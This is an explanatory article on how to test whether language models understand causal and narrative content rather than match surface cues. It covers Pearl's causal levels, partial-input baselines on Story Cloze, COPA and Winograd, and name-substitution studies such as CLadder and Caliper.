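# How to test whether AI systems understand causal and narrative content rather than match patterns

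## What causal and narrative understanding mean, and what counts as pattern matching

A large language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict which words come next. Further training turns it into a system that answers questions and carries out tasks. People ask such systems why sales fell, whether a drug would help, or who in a witness's account knew of the plan. Researchers measure the quality of the answers with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. A high score doesn't show whether the system worked out what led to what or gave the answer that usually goes with similar wording. The difference matters when the usual answer is wrong.

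Philosophers disagree about what understanding is, but many agree that to understand something is to grasp how its parts connect. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) starts from this idea. Causal connections are among the most important, and someone who grasps them can cope with new circumstances and judge what would have happened if things had been different. Testers can check for both abilities. Pattern matching means answering from surface wording, or from remembered associations that usually accompany the right answer, without using the causal or narrative facts that make it right.

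### Causal content

The usual classification of causal questions has three levels, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl calls association, intervention and counterfactuals in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). Association covers what seeing one thing tells us about another, such as what a symptom indicates about a disease. Intervention covers the effects of acting, such as whether taking aspirin will make a headache go away. Counterfactuals help explain what happened in a particular past case, such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped the headache. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) still uses this scheme to sort causal quantities.

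An invented example shows how far the first two levels can diverge. Half of all patients are severely ill (Z = 1) and the rest are mildly ill (Z = 0). Doctors give a drug (X = 1) to half of the patients, favouring severe cases, and recovery (Y = 1) depends on both the drug and the severity.

| | Recovery rate with drug | Recovery rate without drug | Share of treated patients | Share of untreated patients |
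|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (Z = 0) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 20% | 80% |
| Severe (Z = 1) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 80% | 20% |

Someone who only compares the records sees treated patients recover at a rate of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58, and untreated patients at 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72. The drug looks harmful, even though it raises the recovery rate by ten percentage points in both the mild and severe groups. The comparison is misleading because most treated patients had severe cases, while most untreated patients had mild ones.

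To find the drug's effect one has to imagine giving it to everybody, whatever their condition. Pearl writes this as do(X = 1): an outside hand sets the variable, and severity no longer influences who gets the drug. The mix of patients is then that of the whole population, half and half, and the formula becomes

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, z) P(z).

This gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70 with the drug and 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60 without it. The drug helps by 0.10, although the raw association suggested a loss of 0.14.

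This formula holds because severity comes before the treatment and influences both the treatment and the recovery. Z could instead be a complication caused by the drug, with nothing else influencing both drug and recovery. Every figure in the table could then stay the same, but the drug's effect on recovery would include its effect through the complication. The raw comparison, 0.58 against 0.72, would be the right answer, and the drug would be harmful. The two cases differ in the direction of one arrow in the causal model. A causal model consists of variables, arrows showing which directly affect which, and rules that give each variable its value from its causes. For a model of this shape, as Pearl notes, no data on the three variables could confirm or refute the arrows. A reader has to get the direction from the text or from medical knowledge.

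Counterfactual questions require still more information. Suppose a severely ill patient took the drug and recovered, and we want to know whether she would have recovered without it. The recovery rates for severe patients, 0.5 with the drug and 0.4 without, are consistent with very different answers. If the drug never harms anyone, the 40% who would recover unaided are all among the 50% who recover with it, so the chance that she would have recovered anyway is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. But the drug might instead rescue half of severe patients and prevent recovery in a different 40%. Then no one who recovers on the drug would have recovered without it, and her chance is zero. A perfectly run trial would produce the same two rates in both cases. Answering such questions requires what Pearl calls structural equations, the rules that determine each variable's value in the individual case.

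### Narrative content

Stories raise causal questions of all three kinds, and other questions too. Suppose a novel opens with Anna finding her shop burnt out. She blames a rival and breaks with him. Three chapters later, the reader learns that her brother left a stove lit that night and means to keep quiet about it. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026) uses the old term "fabula" for events in the order they happened, and "discourse" for the way the text presents them, including the order of telling. The lit stove comes first in the fabula of Anna's story, although the discourse opens with the burnt shop. A system that assumes events happened in the order they are told will get the sequence backwards, and may get the cause wrong too.

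It also has to distinguish between what is true, what Anna believes and what her brother wants. The stove explains the fire, but only Anna's mistaken belief explains the break with the rival. Narrative content here means events, their causes, the order in which they happen (as distinct from the order in which they are told), and what each character knows and wants.

Existing benchmarks test only part of narrative understanding. *NARRABENCH* (Hamilton, Wilkens and Piper, 2025) lists fifty narrative tasks drawn from literary theory, each with a sample question, and compares 78 benchmarks with them. Half of the benchmarks had no available data. The other 39 covered about 27% of the tasks, and ten of them matched a task exactly according to the paper's table, though its text implies seven. Four benchmarks addressed the order of events, and four addressed characters' motivation, including OpenToM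 and FANToM, which test whether a system can follow characters' differing states of mind. The survey found no benchmarks for events, causality, schemas (the typical sequences that events follow) or focalization (through whose eyes the reader sees a scene).

The survey lists no tests for causality, which slightly overstates the gap. It counted only test sets that were ready to run on any model, which excluded several annotated collections of events. MAVEN-ERE, which it lists under order, and EventStoryLine, which it lists under plot arc, both mention causal relations in their full titles. The taxonomy also has no separate task for what a character knows, so tests of that are listed under motivation. Even so, a careful search in October 2025 found four ready-made tests of sequence and none devoted to what caused an event.

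Part of the reason may be that answers to the question are hard to mark. Hamilton and colleagues class it as perspectival, meaning that reasonable readers can answer it differently, while all but two of the benchmarks they surveyed accept only a fixed answer. One reader might say Anna's shop burned because of the stove, another because her brother is careless, and another because she had let him stay. The drug example has one right answer because its creator wrote down the whole causal model, which novelists rarely do.

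These gaps bear on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Anyone who reports a score on questions about dates and sequence as narrative understanding claims more than the test covered. Reviewers of 445 language-model benchmarks found similar weaknesses well beyond fiction.

### Two hypotheses and what they predict

*Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) gives two explanations for why a system might do well on a test of causal reasoning. Larger models may have acquired an ability to infer causes, or they may only have richer associations with everyday words such as "smoking" and "cancer". Ordinary benchmarks can't distinguish between these explanations, because every question combines causal structure with familiar wording. If "smoking" is replaced with X1 and "cancer" with X2, and all the numbers and arrows stay the same, a system that relies on the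 structure should answer as before, while one that relies on the words should do worse.

A test can also keep most of the words and change the facts. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) does this with pairs of short scenes. In one scene, the soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets warmer. In the other, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets colder. A system with a working model of the kitchen should do about equally well on both, while one that relies on which words usually appear with "soup" and "turns on the stove" should do well on the first and badly on the second.

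A system that understands causal content should make more errors as the causal structure gets harder, such as when there are more variables, longer chains, or a common cause that the text mentions only in passing. Errors from pattern matching should instead be more frequent when the wording is unfamiliar or the familiar answer is false.

A single right answer is weak evidence of understanding because a pattern matcher would usually give it too. Suppose, for illustration, that a system with understanding would get an item right 95% of the time and a pattern matcher 90%. A right answer then multiplies the odds of understanding over pattern matching by 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. If the item's wording points to the wrong answer, the pattern matcher might get it right only 20% of the time, while the system with understanding still gets it right 95% of the time. The factor is then 4.75, and right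 answers to a few independent items like this would be persuasive, although the tester would still have to rule out that the system had the answers stored.

### Block's lookup table

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, describes an extreme case of that possibility. English has finitely many words, so the number of conversations that two people could type within an hour is huge but finite. In Block's example, a large team selects the ones in which the second party always replies sensibly, and a machine stores them. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second line. It does the same after each later message, using only conversations that match the whole exchange so far. It would reply sensibly to anything. In Block's view it has "the intelligence of a toaster",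 since any wit in the replies is the programmers' wit. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other.

Block argues that his machine can refute the claim that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly, even if nobody could build it. This is a claim about what intelligence is, so a counterexample only has to be possible. By his own rough estimate, the machine would need 10^1500 conversations, more than there are particles in the universe.

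The lookup-table objection matters more when testing a real system, because a table too large to build for open conversation is easy to build for a benchmark. A test of 1,000 questions needs only 1,000 rows, and a system whose training data included the questions and answers may hold something close to such a table. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this problem, called contamination, to a student finding the answer key on the internet. A table also cannot answer questions beyond its entries. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so cannot give the answer to 13 × 12. Tests that can generate more new cases than anyone could have stored are therefore appealing.

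Philosophers disagree about what the thought experiment proves. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, reveals its lack of intelligence. If so, the right questions would presumably expose it, though a single answer would not be enough. If Block is right, no amount of questioning is conclusive, and testers also have to look inside the system.

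### Matters of degree

Millière and Buckner suggest treating the idea that a language model is a lookup table, a stored list of conversations, as a null hypothesis. Nobody supposes this is literally true, but it is a simple explanation for the evidence to rule out, much as animal psychologists first try to explain a clever act by reflex or conditioning. When GPT-4 was the leading model, Millière and Buckner concluded that language models do more than this, because the models blend patterns from their training into new outputs. Many different kinds of processing would fit that conclusion.

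Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three tiers of understanding. At the lowest, a model has one internal representation that connects many descriptions of the same thing. At the next, it links such representations into facts and keeps track of them as they change. At the highest, it has found a compact rule that replaces a list of memorised cases. In the drug example, these would be, roughly, recognising that "got better" and "recovered" are the same outcome, keeping track of which patients are severely ill, and applying the weighting formula to numbers it has not seen before. They also argue that the higher mechanisms do not displace the lower ones, which matters more for testing. One model may reproduce some passages from memory, rely on crude word statistics for other tasks, and apply a real rule for others. It therefore makes more sense to ask which mechanism produced the answers on a given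 task than whether the model as a whole understands.

Studdiford and Lupyan think that pattern matching is graded and not necessarily shallow, and that people, whose everyday reasoning is inconsistent in similar ways, rely on it too. A system that has learned to average over a common cause wherever it finds one is, in a sense, matching a pattern. But the pattern lies in the causal facts, and the system will get the right answer under any wording. If pattern matching means answering without the relevant facts, this system is not doing it. Many real systems probably give answers that depend on the facts in some settings and on the wording in others. Tests can measure how widely a system's answers depend on the facts.

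### Competence and performance

Failures need to be interpreted as carefully as successes. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, the use of that capacity on a particular occasion. A nervous student may fail an exam in a subject she knows. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) apply the distinction to language models in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. They use "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a failure always shows missing competence. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) gives the familiar example of models' trouble with the letters in "strawberry". A model receives text in chunks, here perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", and has no direct access to single letters, so its mistake comes more from how it receives the text than from poor reasoning.

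*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example closer to narrative. In a false-belief test, the system must predict what a character who is mistaken about the facts, like Anna, will do. A base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions, may be unable to answer in the required format but may still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to the possible completions.

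The trial scores that Hamilton and colleagues published seem to include another instance. They ran three fairly small open models on seven benchmarks. On TRAM, a test of reasoning about time, GPT-OSS 20B scored 0.0%, while the older and smaller Llama-3 8B scored 59.5%. GPT-OSS scored 100% on a test of emotions. The zero suggests that the scoring program could not read the model's replies. Although this is a guess, because the paper does not look into it, the score should not be treated as a measure of how well the model understands time.

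The distinction between competence and performance applies to successes as well as failures. As *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out, high accuracy does not establish competence unless the test controls for shallow heuristics. A model's defenders can also misuse the distinction to excuse every failure by blaming the test format. This defence deserves weight when someone names the interfering factor and shows that the failure disappears without it.

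### Opposite readings in 2023

Researchers who tested large models on causal questions in 2023 reached opposite conclusions. Kıcıman and colleagues (2023) reported strong causal performance, and Yu and Zhou cite them for the view that larger models had begun to infer causes. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argued in *Causal Parrots* that language models "cannot be causal".

Pearl held in 2018 that systems which learn only from data stay at the level of association, however much data they have. Zečević and colleagues offer an explanation of how a language model could still answer causal questions correctly, other than by luck. Text can state causal facts outright, as when an encyclopedia says that air gets colder as one climbs, while a table of altitudes and temperatures only lists the values. A model that learns which words go together therefore also learns which causal statements go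 with which causal questions. They conjecture that whenever a model gets a causal question right, it does so because the fact was in its training data and fitted the question best. On this view, the model repeats causal knowledge that people gained by measurement and experiment.

Checking the conjecture directly would require tracing the facts in the training data and showing that they were the best answers by the standard of the training objective, which Zečević and colleagues concede is close to infeasible. They instead tested the models on twenty questions that described chains such as "A causes B, B causes C", with up to ten variables, and asked whether one variable caused another. Some questions shuffled the order of the statements or used random letters. Remembered facts about the world don't help with these. GPT-3 got 45% right, Aleph Alpha's Luminous 50% and Meta's OPT 20%. All three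 also answered that a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. When the prompt added that this is what most people say, "but in reality", GPT-3 answered correctly. The addition contained no new fact about weight, only a hint that the question was a trick, so GPT-3's first answer was a poor guide to what it could do.

GPT-4 answered all twenty chain questions correctly, and about nine in ten of 36 questions on everyday physics, but it did no better than the older models at recovering known causal graphs. Zečević and colleagues suspected, but could not prove, that their questions had entered its training data, since an earlier version of the paper was public and they had sent questions through OpenAI's interface. The perfect score could therefore reflect either causal understanding or recall of training data. All of these models are several generations old by the end of 2026,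 and neither conclusion carries over to their successors.

In the chain test, worked examples in the prompt led Luminous to answer "yes" every time. Its score rose from 50% to 75% because "yes" was the right answer to fifteen of the twenty questions.

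## Whether a test can be passed without the story or the causal facts

A system can score well without using the content of the questions, as Luminous did with 75%. The first check on any test is to remove the content a reader should need, such as the story or the causal facts, and measure how well the system still scores. Researchers call this score a partial-input baseline.

### How to run the check

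Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe a four-step test. The tester chooses which part of each item to keep, for example the two possible endings of a story but not the story, and cuts every training and test item down to that part. She then trains a new model on the shortened training items and scores it on the shortened test items. During training, the model can pick up regularities that show only across many items, which a person checking them one by one would miss. With a large language model, testers often skip the training and ask for an answer from the options alone, which is quicker but can miss such regularities.

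Random guessing scores 50% on average with two options and 25% with four. Always giving the same answer can score higher if that answer is right more often than the others. A score obtained without the story or the causal facts should be compared with whichever of these baselines is higher. Guessing scores also vary by chance. On 500 two-option items, a guesser will score between about 46% and 54% about 95% of the time.

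A rough measure of what survives is

(partial-input score − baseline) / (full-input score − baseline).

If a model scores 90% with the story and 70% without it, and guessing gives 50%, half of the margin survives.

### The Story Cloze Test

In the Narrative Cloze, an earlier test of story knowledge, a program ranked guesses for an event removed from a chain. Always guessing "X said" was a very strong strategy. *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues, 2016) offered the Story Cloze Test as a replacement. Each item has four sentences of a story and two possible endings. In one item, Tom takes Sheryl to a carnival and gets down on one knee by the Ferris wheel. In one ending he asks her to marry him, and in the other he wipes mud off his boot.

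The test's designers had the same crowd worker write both endings to each story, so that differences between writers could not reveal the answer. Each ending had to make sense by itself, and three workers rated every completed story. The designers kept only 3,742 of 13,500 items. People scored 100% on these items. The best program scored 58.5%, compared with 51.3% for always choosing the first ending. Mostafazadeh and colleagues concluded that a model that did well would be showing "some level of deeper story understanding".

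A year later, Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, scored 72.4% with a simple statistical classifier that never received the stories. The best published result at the time was 74.7%. The classifier used each ending's length, short word sequences and four-character sequences. It worked because people write differently when trying to write a wrong ending. Wrong endings were slightly shorter (8.47 words on average, against 8.75), had fewer pronouns and used more negative words, such as "hates". The original baselines could hardly have used these differences, because the training corpus held only complete stories and no wrong endings. Schwartz and colleagues trained on the development set, which had both right and wrong endings.

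They also tried a language model that did use the story. It chose the ending with the higher value of

p(ending | story) / p(ending),

which measures how much more likely the story makes that ending. This scored 67.7%, less than the program that ignored the story. Putting the two together gave 75.2%, then a record.

Better models scored higher both with and without the story. Cui, Che and colleagues (2019), in *Discriminative Sentence Modeling for Story Ending Prediction*, used BERT, a language model from 2018, and reached 90.1% with the story and 80.6% with the endings alone. The endings alone were therefore enough to get about three quarters of the model's margin over guessing. On a revised version of the test, the scores were 82.0% and 69.1%, so the endings alone were still enough for about 60% of the margin.

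### COPA and Balanced COPA

The Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA), released in 2011, tests causal judgment directly. In a typical item, the premise is that a man broke his toe, and the system must choose whether the likelier cause is that he got a hole in his sock or that he dropped a hammer on his foot. *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (2019), from Tohoku University and the RIKEN institute, reports that RoBERTa, an improved variant of BERT, still got 59.6% of items right when it was trained on the alternatives alone, with the premise hidden. Some of the cues in the alternatives were very short words. In 55 of the 500 training items, "was" appeared in only one of the two alternatives, and that alternative was correct 62% of the time. When "the" appeared in only one alternative, that alternative was more often wrong.

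The team then checked whether models that received the whole item relied on such cues. They labelled 190 test items easy, because the model without premises had answered them correctly in all three runs, and the other 310 hard. BERT scored 83.9% on the easy items and 71.9% on the hard ones. RoBERTa's gap was smaller, at 91.6% and 85.3%.

Balanced COPA removes these cues from the training set by adding a mirrored version of each of the 500 items, with a new premise that makes the wrong alternative right. In one original item, a stain came out of a shirt, and the right cause is "I bleached the shirt", not "I patched the shirt". In the mirrored version, the shirt no longer has a hole, so patching is the right cause. Every alternative is now right once and wrong once, so a model can't use the alternatives alone to find the answer. After training on this set, BERT scored 74.7% on the easy items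 and 74.4% on the hard ones, and RoBERTa scored 88.9% and 89.0%. Both models had apparently used the cues when they were present in the training data, BERT much more heavily, but both did about as well overall without them.

Balancing does not stop a program from matching words *across* the premise and the alternatives. Older programs that mostly counted how often such words occur together reached 71.4% on COPA. The best of them got 69.0% on the hard items, only three points behind BERT.

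### The Winograd Schema Challenge

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge as a better test of machine intelligence than the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. In his best-known example, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large," the machine must say what is too large. Changing "large" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. The tester picks one sentence from each pair at random, so a clue that doesn't depend on the changed word gives the right answer only half the time. The rules also exclude sentences that can be solved by easy associations, such as one in which a racecar passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

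*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how AI systems came to pass the challenge. At the only contest, in 2016, the best of six entries scored 58% on a preliminary set of pronoun questions. By late 2019, a language model with extra training on similar sentences had reached 90.1% on the standard 273 sentences. Kocijan and colleagues, including people who helped design the challenge and one who built an early successful system, nonetheless concluded that solving the sentences did not prove common sense. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned one of them in 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence and leave understanding unsolved.

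Simple word associations gave the answer in 37 of the 273 sentences, which broke the rules. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and "it" has to be repaired, and people repair roofs, not trees. In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked for subtler cues by deleting both candidates, which leaves fragments such as "doesn't fit into because it is too large", or by keeping only the part with the pronoun. People could not answer these fragments properly. A RoBERTa model scored 60.7% on the first kind and 64.9% on the second, against 50% for guessing. It even solved the trophy sentence and its twin this way, perhaps because the example is common on the web.

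Elazar and colleagues also gave credit only when a model got both sentences in a twin pair right, which lowered RoBERTa's score on the full sentences from 89.7% to 79.4%. Of 136 pairs, the model got both sentences right in 108 and exactly one right in the other 28. Twins have opposite answers, so in those 28 pairs, about a fifth of the total, the model chose the same candidate both times even though the decisive word had changed.

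Elazar and colleagues attribute the apparent progress to lenient scoring, leftover cues, and knowledge that models had learned from large sets of training sentences. This explains why passing the test was weak evidence of understanding. Their evidence covers only models from 2021 and earlier, so it doesn't directly show what later models can do.

### Similar wording in CLEAR-3K

Matching words between statements is also the suspected shortcut in CLEAR-3K, a set of 3,008 pairs of statements from school materials. *CLEAR-3K* (Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar, 2025) tested 21 models on whether the second statement in each pair explains the first. In one pair, the statements are that the cerebellum controls movement and posture and that the medulla controls coughing and sneezing. Both are true and about the brain, but neither explains the other.

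Accuracy is a flattering measure here. Where both statements are true, the second explains the first in 62% of pairs, so always answering "yes" scores 62%. Liu and colleagues therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TP + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP is the number of real explanations that the model accepted and FN the number it rejected. TN is the number of false explanations it rejected and FP the number it accepted. A perfect score is 1, answers unrelated to the truth give about 0, and getting everything wrong gives −1. Qwen3-14B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, accepted 938 real explanations and missed 237, and it rejected 546 false ones and accepted 169. That is 79% accuracy, but

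MCC = (938 × 546 − 169 × 237) / √(1175 × 715 × 1107 × 783) ≈ 0.55.

No model scored above 0.55 on these pairs. Including the pairs with a false statement, which are easier to reject, raised the best score to 0.66. Small models mostly answered "no", and larger ones answered "yes" too often. The smallest Llama model accepted only 12% of the real explanations, while the 70-billion-parameter version accepted 85% of them but also 36% of the false ones.

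Liu and colleagues conclude in a March 2026 conference paper that models confuse similar wording with causal explanation. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the low scores. The false explanations that Qwen3-14B accepted had an average similarity of 0.580, against 0.547 for those it rejected, but individual pairs typically varied from these averages by 0.07 or 0.08. For Phi-4, similarity accounted for only about 10% of the variation in errors. Even that figure is unreliable, because it comes from data simulated to fit Phi-4's averages, and the underlying counts do not match the model's scores in the main results. Similar wording probably leads models to answer "yes" in some cases, but it does not explain most of the errors. All 21 models had downloadable weights and at most 72 billion parameters, so the ceiling of 0.55 does not describe the best systems of December 2026.

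### Answers from background knowledge

Some tests contain no causal facts to remove, because the system is supposed to know them already. Yang, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, examined 39 datasets and tasks and judged that a system could probably solve many of them by recalling what it knows. In one, the system has to say what happens to a block when someone takes away its only support. Yang and colleagues accept that causal reasoning needs such knowledge, but they don't think having it shows that a system can work out the effects of an intervention or answer a counterfactual.

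Stories usually mention causes before their effects, so a system that treats whichever event comes first as the cause will often be right. Other test items are poor, such as one that asks for the effect of a man analysing some soil and offers "He discovered many different elements" and "He did it." The review's general verdict is based on the tests' designs, so it shows where shortcuts are likely but not how much they raise scores. Yang and colleagues thought most highly of CLadder, which puts formal causal questions into short stories, though they suspected that its everyday nouns might still let a model recall the direction of causation. For novels and screenplays, testers can check for remembered answers by asking the questions without supplying the text.

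### What high and low scores leave open

A high score on partial input shows that a shortcut exists, but not that a particular model uses it when given the whole item. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on a task in which a system decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. RoBERTa scored 70% from the second sentence alone and 91% from both. They then picked items that the one-sentence model or a simple word-counting model had got right, and rewrote the first sentence so that the answer changed. In one item, they changed a girl walking an ox in a green field to a girl riding an ox across the Sahara, which made the second sentence, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", true.

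When given both sentences, RoBERTa usually answered correctly after the change. Across the 600 edited items, which included some from a related task, accuracy was between 75% and 90% for seven of the eight kinds of change, but only 42% for items changed from "neither" to "follows". The model could therefore use the context, but for that one kind of change it often seems to have relied on the old cue.

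Current models can sometimes work out what is missing from a test. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave twelve models only the answer options from three question sets. GPT-5 got 55.7% on school science questions, where guessing gives about 25%. In their written reasoning, the models used some crude tricks, such as picking the "messiest" number, but they often tried to guess the hidden question. When a model that did this chose the right option, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose a wrong one. Inferring a question from its answer options takes some knowledge of the subject, so this kind of success is hard to dismiss as a shallow trick. However, the written reasoning may not show how the model actually reached its answer, and Balepur and colleagues could not rule out that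 the model had seen the questions in training.

In *From Small to Large* (2026), the strongest of twelve current models reconstructed about a quarter of hidden medical questions from their answer options. As of November 2026, such results could still have come from inference or memory. One remedy is to show the options only after the model has reasoned about the question. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025), a study of 27 models, found that multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to performance as long as the options were withheld in this way.

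To find out whether a model uses a cue, a tester has to change the cue without changing the relevant facts. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) does this with models that search the records of failed AI agents for the step that went wrong. Each edit moves a cue but leaves the error where it was, so any change in the model's answer is due to the cue.

A *low* partial-input score doesn't clear a test either, since a shortcut may need two parts of an item at once. Feng and colleagues built an extreme case for the two-sentence task. They put one meaningless code word in the first sentence and another in the second, and the combination gave the answer:

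| | Second sentence has B | Second sentence has D | Second sentence has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence has A | follows | neither | contradicts |
| First sentence has C | contradicts | follows | neither |
| First sentence has E | neither | contradicts | follows |

Each row and each column contains every answer once, so neither code word alone helps predict the answer. A model that receives both can score 100% without understanding the sentences.

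They found a milder case in real data. A BERT model scored 70.1% from the second sentence alone. Adding the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%, so the model solved 15% of the items that had looked safe. In one of these items, the noun was "camera" and the second sentence said that a boy was crying. The right answer was "contradicts", probably because children in photographs are usually smiling.

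## Rewording questions while keeping the answer the same

A tester can keep the whole test item and change only wording that doesn't affect the correct answer, such as by replacing "smoking" with "X1". A system that uses only the stated causal facts would give the same answer, so a changed answer means the wording affected it. Rewording can also reveal shortcuts that deleting part of the item would miss, because deletion exposes only the shortcuts that still work afterward.

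Unchanged answers prove less than changed ones, because they show only that the system doesn't depend on the particular words the tester changed. A system that says "no" to everything also passes, and so does one that ignores the names and compares the first two numbers in the question. The tester also has to allow for chance, because many models answer differently from one run to the next. If a model is right 90% of the time on each attempt, two independent attempts at the same yes-or-no question, without any rewording, will disagree 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time.

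### How CLadder generates questions

In 2023, Zhijing Jin and colleagues released CLadder, a program that writes yes-or-no causal questions, along with a ready-made set of about 10,000. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), each item combines a causal graph, a query, an engine that computes the answer, and a template that turns everything into English. The ten types of query span Pearl's three levels. The right answer depends only on the graph, the numbers and the query, so the nouns can change without changing the answer.

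In one intervention question, an alarm rings for 42% of people who don't drink coffee and 66% of those who do, and the system must say whether drinking coffee raises the chance of the alarm ringing. In a harder question, talent and hard work both help students get into elite institutions, and the two have a correlation of −0.66 among those admitted. The system must say whether talent affects hard work in this group. The correct answer is no. The correlation is an example of collider bias, which appears here because an admitted student with little talent has usually worked hard.

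CLadder includes a test of rewording because its stories use three kinds of names. Some stories use everyday causes and effects, some swap in an unrelated variable (ear shape affects tar deposits in the lungs), and some use invented words such as "zory" and "gwet" (examples from *CRAwDAD*, Vamosi 2025). In the original 2023 tests, GPT-4 scored 62.3% with everyday names, 60.5% with unrelated ones and 63.1% with nonsense. A prompt that led it through the steps of a causal calculation raised all three scores to about 70%. These figures don't support Yang and colleagues' suspicion that familiar nouns might give answers away, although 62% on yes-or-no questions is only modestly better than guessing, so there was little success for familiar nouns to explain.

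### Caliper's results

Yu and Zhou's *Caliper*, published in June 2026, makes the comparison on matched questions. They drew 1,500 everyday CLadder questions, 500 from each level, and replaced only the variable names with placeholders. They tested five small models (3.8 to 14 billion parameters) and nine large ones (70 billion to about a trillion). The small models' average scores are below, with the drops computed before rounding.

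| Level | Everyday names | Placeholders | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | 50.8% | 51.2% | −0.4 |
| Intervention | 61.8% | 54.2% | 7.6 |
| Counterfactual | 56.0% | 53.4% | 2.7 |

On intervention questions, the large models fell by almost as much, 6.7 points (from 64.2% to 57.5%), so scale alone evidently didn't remove the effect. Only one, Hermes-3, did better with placeholders, and only slightly.

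The small models' accuracy fell most on questions about whether a treatment causes an outcome, from 72.0% to 61.3%. The change also depended heavily on the story. Accuracy dropped by 21.3 points on vaccine stories and 12.1 on smoking stories, but rose by 8.8 points on stories about water. (The vaccine figure is an average across models, with a standard deviation of 15.4 points.) When Yu and Zhou ran the same models on CLadder's nonsense stories, replacing "zory" with X1 made almost no difference. They conclude that the models' scores mostly reflect remembered associations with everyday words.

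Such associations could help a model answer CLadder questions. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) found that CLadder's code gives each story its own list of permitted probabilities. In the easy setting, the effects in the everyday stories run in consistent directions, and the hard setting reverses them. Knowing a question's story is therefore often enough to predict the answer, whatever the numbers.

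### What one-word answers can show

The drop on intervention questions is good evidence that names influenced these models under these conditions, since 13 of the 14 did worse without them. The comparisons meant to rule out other explanations are weaker. Yu and Zhou take the steady score on association questions as a sign that placeholders don't make questions harder in general. But the small models scored only 50.8% on those questions to begin with, which is about what guessing would produce, so their scores had little room to fall.

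The nonsense stories have the same problem. Qwen2.5-7B answered "no" to every intervention question about them, Mistral-7B answered "yes" to 92%, and the other three models scored near chance. Changing the names again could hardly have lowered these scores.

The models also couldn't write out their working before answering. Yu and Zhou scored the small models on the first token, or chunk of text, of each reply and told the large ones to output only the answer. The earlier drug example required four multiplications and two additions before the comparison. A model that has to do all of this before its first word may well fall back on what it learned about vaccines in training.

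Yu and Zhou also tried longer prompts on the small models. With the step-by-step prompt from the original CLadder tests, 48% of replies contained no readable yes or no. Yu and Zhou counted these as wrong, which put average accuracy at 30.9%, far below guessing. They had capped replies at 256 tokens, so many may have been cut off before giving an answer. Five solved examples in the prompt cut the average drop to 1.4 points, mostly because several models got worse on the original questions. But with the examples, Qwen2.5-14B scored 72.2% on the placeholder version, higher than its 64.0% on the everyday version without them. At least one small model could therefore answer without the everyday names when it had a few solved cases to follow.

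Yu and Zhou tested DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, separately from the 14 other models. It lost only 3.2 points on CLadder. About a fifth of its replies were also unreadable.

Some of the substitutions also went wrong. In one printed example, about a drug and freckles, the outcome is X3 in the premises but X2 in the question, although X2 had stood for "treatment". In another, people "drink coffee" in the premises, but the question is about "X2 coffee". The error changed the meaning of the freckles question, so a changed answer to it isn't evidence about causal reasoning. Yu and Zhou acknowledge some awkward grammar and argue that it can't explain the pattern of results, but they don't mention swapped variables. Invented one-word names are easier to replace cleanly, which may partly explain why the drop vanished on the nonsense stories. It is unclear how common the fault is, since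 Yu and Zhou print only three examples and chose them for their large falls in confidence.

Yu and Zhou describe all 14 models as open-weight, and none came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. *Caliper* therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that when these models had to answer immediately, familiar names accounted for much of their limited success on intervention questions.

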